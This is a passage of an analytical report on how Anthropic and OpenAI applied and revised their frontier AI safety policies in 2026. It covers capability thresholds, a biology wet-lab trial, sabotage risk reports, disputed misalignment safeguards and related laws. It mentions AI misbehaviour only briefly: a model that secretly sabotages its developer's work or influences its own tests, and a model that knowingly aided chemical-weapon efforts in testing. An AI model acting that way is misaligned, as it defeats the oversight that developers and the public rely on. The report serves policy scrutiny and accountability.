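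The tasks imitated the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. Participants received safety training but no other instruction in laboratory work. They had to work out a method and pick the right supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

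Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial also could not reliably detect a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

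After seeing the low completion rates, they ran a further analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data were consistent with anything from a modest reduction to more than a 2.5-fold increase. They put the probability of some benefit at about 85 percent.

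In cell culture, 69 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial could understate the danger because participants had only four hours of training in how to use the models, 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image, and more capable models have come out since. It could also overstate the danger because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA work, and never asked anyone to carry out the whole process. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

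This is almost certainly the trial Anthropic meant in February 2026 when it wrote that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" with ambiguous results. Anthropic did not name the trial, but in September 2025 it had announced that it was co-sponsoring a laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes the same design: novices, a laboratory of the same biosafety level, and a control group with internet access only. Hong and colleagues list the Forum and Sentinel Bio as funders and thank four Anthropic employees for help with the study. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their main outcome in advance.

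The result surprised most of the experts who had made forecasts. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. He says such evidence will usually arrive late. The trial took a team of four more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out, while a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding on its release. He suggests running large trials about every six months to check the quicker tests. He also argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since classifiers against weapons misuse probably took months to develop.

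The trial changed little for Anthropic's policy, because an inconclusive result could not show that a model was below the threshold. The ambiguity did more harm outside the company, where Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to act. Anthropic admitted that its uncertainty made a weak case for action.

### Safeguards applied in doubt

OpenAI, like Anthropic, took the more cautious option when it was unsure about biology. In July 2025 it began treating ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. It applied the same safeguards to the main models that followed. Developers therefore do not always respond to uncertainty about a threshold by choosing weaker safeguards.

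A safeguard also has to cover the people who use the model, and Anthropic's left out a large group of them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from May 2025 until April 2026 the company's classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms, where contractors rate answers for use in training. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The RSP allowed different safeguards for trusted users, but few readers would have expected such a large group. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, almost a year after it had announced that its ASL-3 protections were active.

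The companies differed more on cyberattacks. In its safety report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, OpenAI judged the model to be below the High threshold but expected other models to cross it soon. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, OpenAI again lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but treated it as High anyway.

Anthropic did not face the same decision about Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in the same week, because it had removed cyberattacks from its thresholds in October 2024. No cybersecurity score could trigger a required safeguard, even though the model had reached the top of the scale on the company's cybersecurity tests. It scored about 100 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, when allowed 30 attempts at each. Anthropic voluntarily promised harder tests and better monitoring.

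### How Anthropic judged AI R&D-4

Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and an affirmative case about misaligned goals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model concludes that it had not crossed the threshold.

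The automated tests no longer supported that conclusion, because Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could straightforwardly rule out that a model had reached the threshold. The company relied instead on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complicated tasks, and on a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 believed that Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job, even with the improvements in prompting and tools they expected soon.

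These employees knew the model well and knew what the job involved, so their opinion is valuable. But there were only 16 of them, and they worked for the company whose product they were judging. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, a unanimous "no" would be compatible with about 17 percent of the whole staff disagreeing.

The system card also contains contrary evidence. On one research task, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well in an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organizes its work. Anthropic thought it plausible that models with very good scaffolds were close to the threshold, and some of the people surveyed thought this was already true of Opus 4.6. Anthropic also disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model extensively to repair the software used to test it. The company saw no significant risk in this for Opus 4.6 but warned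 that a misaligned model could one day influence its own tests.

Going by the plain wording of the threshold, Anthropic was probably right that the model had not crossed it. "Fully automate" sets a high bar, and a model that can do most of a junior researcher's short tasks may still be unable to manage a project for weeks or work with colleagues. But the policy also required Anthropic to show that the model was far enough below the threshold, and the evidence for that was much weaker. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its previous top model, Anthropic had already written that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". It repeated the sentence for Opus 4.6. Under a rule that counts doubt in favor of stronger safeguards, that admission is a fairly good argument for treating the threshold as crossed. The later argument over dropping the pause promise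 was partly about whether the promise had distorted such judgments.

METR (2026) reviewed a related claim in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Claude model automating research in any field. After seeing some unpublished material, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. It found significant problems with the rigor of the overall argument and with how Anthropic interpreted some of its results. The claim may still be true, but the review suggests that staff judgment was an unreliable replacement for tests that were no longer informative.

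### The sabotage report and the affirmative case

When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model more capable than that one, so that its compliance would not depend on a subjective ruling about AI R&D-4. The reports cover whether a model might secretly undermine the company's work and what would prevent it. Anthropic published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026, a few days after the model's launch. According to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026), Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low in the 53-page report but disclosed that the model had knowingly supported efforts toward chemical weapons in some tests.

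In content, the sabotage report and the affirmative case were supposed to be nearly the same. Anthropic had promised to write the reports to the standard that AI R&D-4 required. The differences lay in the consequences:

- An affirmative case was a required safeguard. Without an adequate one, Anthropic would have had to restrict the model or find an interim measure that gave the same assurance. The policy attached no such consequence to a poor sabotage report.
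- Anthropic could publish the sabotage report after the launch, because it had ruled that the threshold was uncrossed. Outsiders therefore had no chance to criticize it before customers got the model.
- The promise to write the reports was in a system card, so Anthropic could change it without the procedure for amending the RSP.

The wording of that promise also left Anthropic to decide which models qualify. On February 10, Anthropic corrected the Opus 4.6 card so that the promise covered "all future frontier models" exceeding Opus 4.5, instead of "all future models", to match its original wording. On its policy page the same day, Anthropic described the promise as covering models "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5.

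Even so, the arrangement counts in favor of the RSP. Because a threshold was approaching, Anthropic did most of the work that crossing it would have required, though it could have relied on its survey alone. It benefited from the analysis but avoided a test of whether the analysis was good enough. Two weeks later, it replaced the AI R&D-4 threshold.

### A harder judgment about state weapons programs

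Anthropic had no similar substitute for its other open threshold, CBRN-4, which covered substantial help to a moderately resourced state's weapons program. A finding that Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold would have required ASL-4 safeguards, most of which the company had never specified.

The automated tests had again stopped being useful, so Anthropic turned to experts. In one trial, participants with the model did about twice as well as a control group at inventive biology problems, but the expert judges did not broadly consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. In another, experts who used the model to write a protocol for making a difficult virus made significantly fewer critical errors, but enough remained to make the protocols unworkable. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful in this trial than Opus 4.5.

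Anthropic concluded that the threshold was uncrossed, but said the decision was "less clear" than it would have liked. It had a limited understanding of what state programs lack and how a model might supply it, partly because it could not access restricted information. The errors in the protocols are real evidence, and better evidence than a staff survey. But a company that does not know which abilities matter most can't be sure it has tested the right ones, and a finding that the threshold had been crossed would probably have stopped the release.

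### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing misalignment safeguards

OpenAI's dispute concerned a threshold it had agreed to treat as crossed. The company classed GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity and introduced several safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and used classifiers to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that OpenAI also held back full API access, which would let customers automate the model at scale, and reserved the most sensitive uses for vetted security professionals.

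The framework also called for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. Nolan (2026) set out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

| Source of the reading | When OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Before large-scale internal use of a model with High cybersecurity capability |
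| The Midas Project | Whenever a model is High in cybersecurity, so GPT-5.3-Codex needed them |
| OpenAI's safety report on the model, February 2026 | Only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, so GPT-5.3-Codex did not need them |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had used the safety report to clarify what it meant. It added that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in the company's tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

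The critics' reading fits the text better. OpenAI could have made long-range autonomy a condition of this safeguard in April 2025, since the same framework lists it separately as an area for research. It did not, and it announced the condition only when it released a model that benefited from it. OpenAI's reading does make some sense as policy. A model that loses track of its work after a short time is less likely to carry out a cyberattack that nobody asked for, so the extra safeguards might achieve little.

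OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cybersecurity differently from uncertainty about autonomy. It could not prove that the model was High in cybersecurity, but it applied the safeguards against misuse as a precaution. It had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests, yet it left that safeguard out. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

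OpenAI put the narrower reading in the safety report, where critics found it within days. It could instead have amended the framework before the launch and explained why. Publishing the reading in the report was more open than saying nothing, but it meant that OpenAI decided what its own promise meant when the promise was inconvenient.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with the law. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official had ruled on the complaint when Nolan reported it on February 10.

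### What the laws require

The dispute had legal weight because of SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law also bans materially misleading statements about compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can enforce it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

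The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027, so it did not cover the launches of February 2026.

| Rule | A developer that departs from its framework | A developer that changes its framework | Does it forbid lowering a safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
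| SB 53 | Breaks the law | Publishes the new text and its reasons | No |
| EU code of practice | Breaks its commitments under the code | Records what changed and why, and sends the update to the EU's AI Office | Only if the remaining risk would be unacceptable |
| RAISE Act | Breaks the law | Publishes the new text and its reasons | No |

The European code goes furthest. Signatories may continue developing or selling a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must first reduce the risks, if necessary by keeping the model off the market. This resembles the 2023 promise to pause. But each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could drop a particular safeguard and argue that the others are enough. The code does set some minimum standards. For example, signatories' security must address threats from insiders, although they have considerable choice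 about how.

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped the ban and followed California's approach.

Under SB 53, a company whose safeguard is late can lawfully change the requirement if it explains why, but it can't ignore it. This encourages companies to amend their requirements openly rather than violate them quietly. It also gives them a reason to write vague requirements, since a regulator will find it harder to prove that a company broke one. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law as setting a very low floor, because companies must be honest about their plan but can choose what it contains and change it when they need to. If the Attorney General took up the complaint against OpenAI, a court might have to decide whether a clarification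 in a safety report can narrow a published framework or is a material change that needs its own justification.

A developer can also choose which document it is legally accountable for. Anthropic addresses these laws partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and still describes the RSP as voluntary. If the stricter promises are only in the voluntary document, the duty to follow a published framework may not cover them.

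## Anthropic's February 2026 policy and its later amendments

On February 24, 2026, two weeks after publishing the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote its whole policy as v3.0. Anthropic had described v2.2 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that commitment in the new version.

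Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives two lists of safeguards for each capability threshold. The first contains the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do. The second contains those it thinks every leading developer should adopt. Anthropic does not promise to follow the second list if other developers don't, because less careful companies could take the lead while it paused.

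| Threshold in v3.0 | What v2.2 required | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons: significant help for people with basic technical training | ASL-3 safeguards, also for nuclear and radiological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more dangerous; precautions against opportunistic theft |
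| Novel chemical and biological weapons: significant help for stronger groups, such as expert-backed teams | ASL-4 safeguards expected for help to state programs, mostly unspecified | ASL-3 protections over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers; security of about SL4 |
| High-stakes sabotage: a trusted model could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely | No separate threshold | Describe the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | A strong argument that the models will not do this |
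| Automated research: a model could dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case at AI R&D-4; at least ASL-4 security at AI R&D-5 | Security research, monitoring of AI development, alignment tests, red-teaming and public reports | Security of about SL4, protection against all insiders, and a strong argument that the models lack dangerous goals |

Anthropic no longer lists nuclear and radiological weapons, or cyberattacks, which v2.2 had kept under investigation. It did not explain these removals. Williams and Freund suggest that it may now consider such risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

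### Where the strongest requirements went

Under v2.2, Anthropic would have needed security against theft by states before it could keep training models that dramatically accelerated AI research. Williams and Freund equate that standard with SL4 on RAND's scale. v3.0 includes SL4 only in its recommendations for the industry. For models with that capability, Anthropic itself plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on unusually strong security, so it could have such a model without SL4 and still comply with its policy.

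Anthropic recommends that developers defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. This recommendation depends on politics, because two countries that both joined such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights.

The recommendation on insiders is much stricter than v2.2. A developer whose model automates research should be able to stop misuse by its most privileged engineers and even its chief executive. This would answer much of Ryan Greenblatt's objection to the 2025 exemption, but it is only advice to the industry.

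Under v3.0, Anthropic also no longer has to produce an affirmative case. It instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" about sabotage and dangerous goals. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation on sabotage, which applies as soon as such sabotage is plausible, probably earlier than the AI R&D-4 threshold did. Much of the same analysis may appear sooner, in a public report, but a weak argument would no longer prevent Anthropic from proceeding.

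Anthropic also merged its two thresholds for AI research into one by removing AI R&D-4, the entry-level researcher threshold, and keeping the AI R&D-5 test of two years of progress in one year. Two weeks earlier, it had found AI R&D-4 increasingly hard to rule out. The remaining threshold is much further away, so Anthropic can rule it out with less evidence.

Anthropic also dropped its rule that called for stronger safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. Under v3.0, a model crosses the research threshold when Anthropic determines that it has.

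Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, including the ASL-3 protections, and weakened only its promises about future ones. They say Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if a rival was careless, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

That finding is correct for the protections, but Anthropic's promise about them changed slightly. The ASL-3 standard required defenses that withstood persistent attempts at misuse, so Anthropic would have had to improve them as attackers improved. Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve its protections, and names its first Constitutional Classifiers as the minimum for the part of the defense that classifiers provide. It expects to keep up with attackers but does not guarantee it.

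### When Anthropic still promises to delay

In Appendix A, Anthropic makes three promises that depend on its competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Evidence needed | Anthropic's promise | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and leads | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, unless it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
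| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, is careful | Strong evidence that all of them can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| Any competitor has a much better safeguard | Strong evidence of the improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Suppose Anthropic and two competitors all have models that can automate AI research. If both competitors can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic must match them or wait. The appendix does not oblige Anthropic to wait if even one of them can't show this, or if Anthropic can't find out what one of them is doing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

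When Anthropic is ahead, the policy also requires stronger evidence for delaying than for resuming. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence of its lead, but it can resume as soon as it no longer believes the lead is significant.

Neither promise to delay covers weapons. If a model could help a team design a new pathogen but could not automate AI research, and its safeguards were late, the appendix would not require a delay even if Anthropic were far ahead of everyone. Anthropic does promise ASL-3 protections for such a model whatever its rivals do, but Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not provide them.

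Only the promise to match better safeguards can apply to models below the research threshold. Anthropic does not say why this promise includes no commitment to delay, though its argument about competition suggests a reason. Even if one rival has a better classifier, the others may not be careful, and they could pull ahead while Anthropic built its own. The promise could also apply to many safeguards at once, and pausing to match each one might mean pausing often. Because of the condition on cost, Anthropic would not have to match a competitor that achieved SL4 at enormous expense.

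### Risk Reports

Anthropic's main replacement for fixed requirements is the Risk Report, which it must publish every three to six months. Each report covers every model Anthropic offers to the public, whereas a system card usually describes one new release. Risk Reports also cover internal models that pose significant extra risk, including any that do large-scale, fully autonomous research.

For each threat, Anthropic describes how a catastrophe could happen, what its models can do and which safeguards it has. It then estimates the remaining absolute risk, says whether it has crossed a threshold and compares its safeguards with its own recommendations for the industry. It must also explain why the benefits of its models justify the risk, and review past decisions to use powerful models internally.

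However, a finding of high risk has no automatic consequence, and Anthropic can continue after explaining why. It can also release a model before the next report, but it must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one. Anthropic is not fully bound by the safeguards it describes, because it promises either to keep to them or to report noteworthy changes, usually in a later report.

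The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and any release or development plans that follow from it, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But if marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. This is stricter than the old procedure, which gave the Trust no veto.

If Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk from AI is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must also report how its abilities and safeguards compare with those of its competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic does not have to call its own scaling unsafe, as METR had suggested in 2023, but it promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk. Anthropic itself judges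 whether marginal risk played a "major" role.

In the second report, which The Next Web dates to August 14, 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for known types of weapons also worsened, after Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers had not covered its contractors' conversations. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in it because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

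Anthropic published these unflattering findings within its self-imposed six-month deadline, which is fairly good evidence that the reports can reveal unwelcome information. None of the new ratings triggered a required safeguard, so the findings are no evidence that the reports can stop a release.

### The narrow trigger for external review

Anthropic must commission an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted". A redaction is significant if outsiders could not meaningfully judge the report's conclusions from the public version. Anthropic could therefore withhold most of a report on a model just below the research threshold without having to show a reviewer the full text. It could also forgo review of a report on a much more powerful model if it published nearly all of that report.

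When a review does happen, the reviewers work under good conditions. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff. They see everything the company can legally show them, and they may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential details. But they receive the report only after the chief executive has approved it, at about the same time as the board, and are asked to comment within 30 days.

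No model met the trigger when v3.0 took effect, though Anthropic was running trial reviews. After its critical review of the first Risk Report, METR reviewed an expected revision and anticipated that Anthropic would change the public report accordingly. METR's work suggests that outside reviewers can improve a report even without the power to delay a model.

In April 2026, Anthropic allowed the Trust to demand a review of any Risk Report. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not demanded one for the August report, and he thought it should at least do so next time.

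### What happened to the Roadmap goals

Anthropic's other replacement is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding safety goals with target dates. Anthropic promises to report whether it meets them and to "strive to avoid" making them easier simply because it has failed. Anthropic (2026) records every change to the list, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording. The table shows the goals Anthropic had closed by October 19, 2026.

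| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Write an internal report on keeping customer data to detect misuse | April 1, 2026 | Met on March 29; no follow-up goal |
| List what an isolated research network would need, with costs | May 15, later September 30, 2026 | "Broadly" met after a delay |
| Build a prototype that checks which model weights produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Met |
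| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risk | July 1, 2026 | Recorded as met on July 8 |
| Find jailbreaks better than all outside bounty hunters together | January 1, 2027 | Met on October 6, 2026 |
| Check Claude's training and behavior against its published principles | October 1, 2026 | Reworded in July; partly met, then retired |

The jailbreak goal is the best evidence that a nonbinding goal can lead to research. In February, Anthropic called it a research problem and was only moderately confident of solving it. By October, Anthropic had built an automated system and compared it with the best human entries on eight weapons questions, against three generations of classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the bounty programs had run for weeks or months. Anthropic set the test and judged the result, and had not yet published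 the details.

In May, Anthropic postponed its study of isolated networks by four and a half months. These networks would be cut off from ordinary connections to make theft harder. Anthropic moved staff to a broader security effort and had also become skeptical that such networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, but had not focused on the physical security in the original idea. It did plan to run some models in isolated environments soon. The delay looks more like a change of priorities than an attempt to hide a failure, and Anthropic announced it ten days before the deadline.

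Anthropic retired the only goal devoted mainly to alignment, which means making sure the models themselves do not act harmfully. It had promised to check samples of its training data against Claude's Constitution, its public description of how the model should behave. It also planned to test its alignment methods on deliberately misaligned models and to use interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings.

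Anthropic did some of the work on each goal. Interpretability became an important part of its assessments, and it tested its arguments on misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. The check on training data found nothing that other reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. The company said it would spend more time considering which alignment goals would be useful, and left the Roadmap with no dated alignment goal.

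It is reasonable to drop a check that finds nothing, but the testing fell short on the same kind of evidence that an affirmative case would have needed. When Anthropic fell short of a Roadmap goal, it explained this publicly and looked for a better goal.

Anthropic still thinks its models could plausibly automate large research teams by early 2027. Its remaining goals include automated investigations of cyberattacks and central monitoring of its AI development, both due on January 1, 2027. The broader security effort is not due until July 1, 2027, so Anthropic could develop such a model before the work is finished. It says only that it expects to have met most of the goals by then.

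### Four amendments in four months

Anthropic amended v3.0 four times between April and July 2026. The table leaves out the smallest changes.

| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| v3.1, April 2 | Gives a new definition of automated research | Clearer; stricter than one reading of the old text |
| v3.1, April 2 | Says that Anthropic may pause when the policy does not require it | No new duty |
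| v3.2, April 29 | Lets the Trust demand external reviews, requires its approval of reviewers and entitles it to regular briefings | Tightened |
| v3.3, May 26 | Revises the threshold for novel weapons | Mostly harder to cross |
| v3.4, July 8 | Adds a second comparison to the definition of automated research | Harder to cross |
| v3.4, July 8 | Gives the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, no longer to all staff with regular clearance | Loosened |
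| v3.4, July 8 | Requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public report | Tightened |

The statement about pausing confirmed a freedom that Anthropic already had and used that summer. Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" a pause even in cases that Appendix A does not cover. This gives some indication of its intentions, but Anthropic could consider a pause, decide against it, and still comply with the policy.

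Fewer employees will now see the full report. This also matters because Anthropic had pointed out in v3.0 that many employees would see it and could object if the public version hid too much. Anthropic now wants to protect some highly sensitive information as the company grows. Two hundred readers is still a lot, and other staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version, but Anthropic can choose who the two hundred are.

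The definition of automated research changed most. Anthropic explained in April that "compress two years" of progress into one could mean either faster overall progress or more productive researchers, and that it had meant the former. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) therefore gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI capabilities improve at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, automation is a plausible reason, and the trend could bring even greater acceleration.

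Doubling the rate of progress means achieving two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be nine times nine, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not achieve this, because other things, such as computing power, also limit progress.

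In July, Anthropic made the second route harder. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest rate the company has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Suppose that rate was ninefold a year, but progress without AI would now have slowed to threefold. If AI tools raised it back to ninefold, Anthropic would make two years of expected progress in one. That would meet the v3.1 requirement but not the v3.4 one, because progress would only match the earlier rate.

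Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, overall progress may not speed up. That is a good reason to exclude the example if the worry is runaway progress, but a weaker one if the worry is sabotage. Whatever the overall pace, a company that relied on AI to triple its yearly progress would depend on the models for much of its research, perhaps including tests of their own safety. The separate sabotage threshold covers that danger but does not commit Anthropic to a delay.

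Because "highly capable" refers to this threshold, a higher threshold also means that the promises to delay in Appendix A and the duty to obtain an outside review take effect later. On its website, Anthropic said the April amendments did not significantly change the substance of the policy. In the changelog, it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the definition of automated research.

### The novel-weapons threshold and Claude Mythos 5

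On May 26, 2026, Anthropic revised CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Two weeks later, it judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5, had not crossed the threshold.

| Part of the definition | Before v3.3 | From v3.3 | Effect on crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps a group make or obtain a weapon and use it | Substitutes for scarce experts, from designing the agent to spreading it | Harder |
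| Potential damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier |
| Typical group | Moderately resourced, with expert support | Well-resourced, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs | Probably easier |
| Point of comparison | Not stated | What the group could do with the best AI models of 2023 | Clearer |

The scarce experts are perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists. Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to complete work that would otherwise require recruiting one of them.

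Each version of the threshold covers some models that the other does not. A model that fully replaced a specialist for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one. A model that greatly reduced a team's errors in designing something far worse, but could not help to spread it, might cross only the old one. The second kind of model seems likely to come first, because models usually become useful assistants before they can replace an expert from start to finish. The new threshold is therefore probably harder to cross in practice, even though Anthropic lowered the level of damage.

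The change has a reasonable justification. "Significantly help" is vague, and a model that saves a team of experts some reading time has not made many more groups dangerous. If a shortage of specialists is the main obstacle, testing whether a model removes that shortage addresses the concern more directly. But the new definition leaves no margin for error, because a model crosses the threshold only once the obstacle is gone. A developer that waits until then to strengthen its safeguards may be too late.

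In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This closely resembles the first part of the old definition, so under that definition Anthropic would have found it much harder to conclude that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold. It would have had to argue that the help did not extend to weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The old wording might well have led to a different result, but the statement alone does not prove that.

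Anthropic said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern" and gave no fuller explanation in its changelog. The dates do not show why Anthropic made the change, since it may have found the old wording unworkable while testing its models or planned the revision long before. A longer explanation would still have been useful because the change could affect such a close decision. As late as October, the Roadmap still used the old wording for the threshold.

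The choice of wording probably made little difference to how Anthropic protected Mythos 5. According to gentic.news, Anthropic applied protective measures for both weapons thresholds, although it thought the model had crossed only the lower one. Under v3.0, crossing the higher threshold would have required ASL-3 protections over a wider range of uses and some advice to policymakers. It would not have required SL4, which v3.0 only recommended, but Anthropic would have had to discuss in its next Risk Report whether it met that recommendation.

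The February rewrite mattered much more. Under v2.2, a finding that Mythos 5 could substantially help a state program would have required the ASL-4 safeguards. Those were unfinished, so Anthropic would probably have had to delay the model or amend the policy again.

gentic.news argues that tests too weak to prove that a model has crossed a threshold will push developers toward deciding that it hasn't. It proposes intermediate warning levels, at which uncertainty would count in favor of caution. Anthropic's old rule on doubt did something similar. By applying the extra protections to Mythos 5 anyway, the company acted much as that rule would have required at the ASL-3 level, but it was free not to.

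In the August Risk Report, Anthropic again did not go as far as saying that its models could replace the scarce experts. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low but emphasized substantial uncertainty, according to the investment platform Webull.

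## The argument over dropping the pause promise

The February 2026 rewrite started two easily confused arguments, one over whether Anthropic was right to drop the pause promise and one over whether it had misled people by making it. Oliver Habryka, one of the company's sharpest critics, answers yes to both. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes him on this. He thinks the old policy was "obviously unworkable", but that Anthropic should never have published it and should answer for breaking its promises.

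Anthropic defended the change in a short announcement. Holden Karnofsky gave a much longer defense in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, speaking for himself. Between them they make four claims:

- Anthropic could not have had the higher safeguards ready in time.
- A developer that pauses alone hands the lead to less careful ones.
- The evidence of danger is too ambiguous for a pause to work as an alarm.
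- The promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

Karnofsky says he wanted to fix flaws in the policy's design, and was not reacting to a sudden rise in danger or to fresh disappointment with governments. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025. One reader of his post pointed out that he stands to gain a great deal if Anthropic goes public, because he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

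### Whether the safeguards could be ready in time

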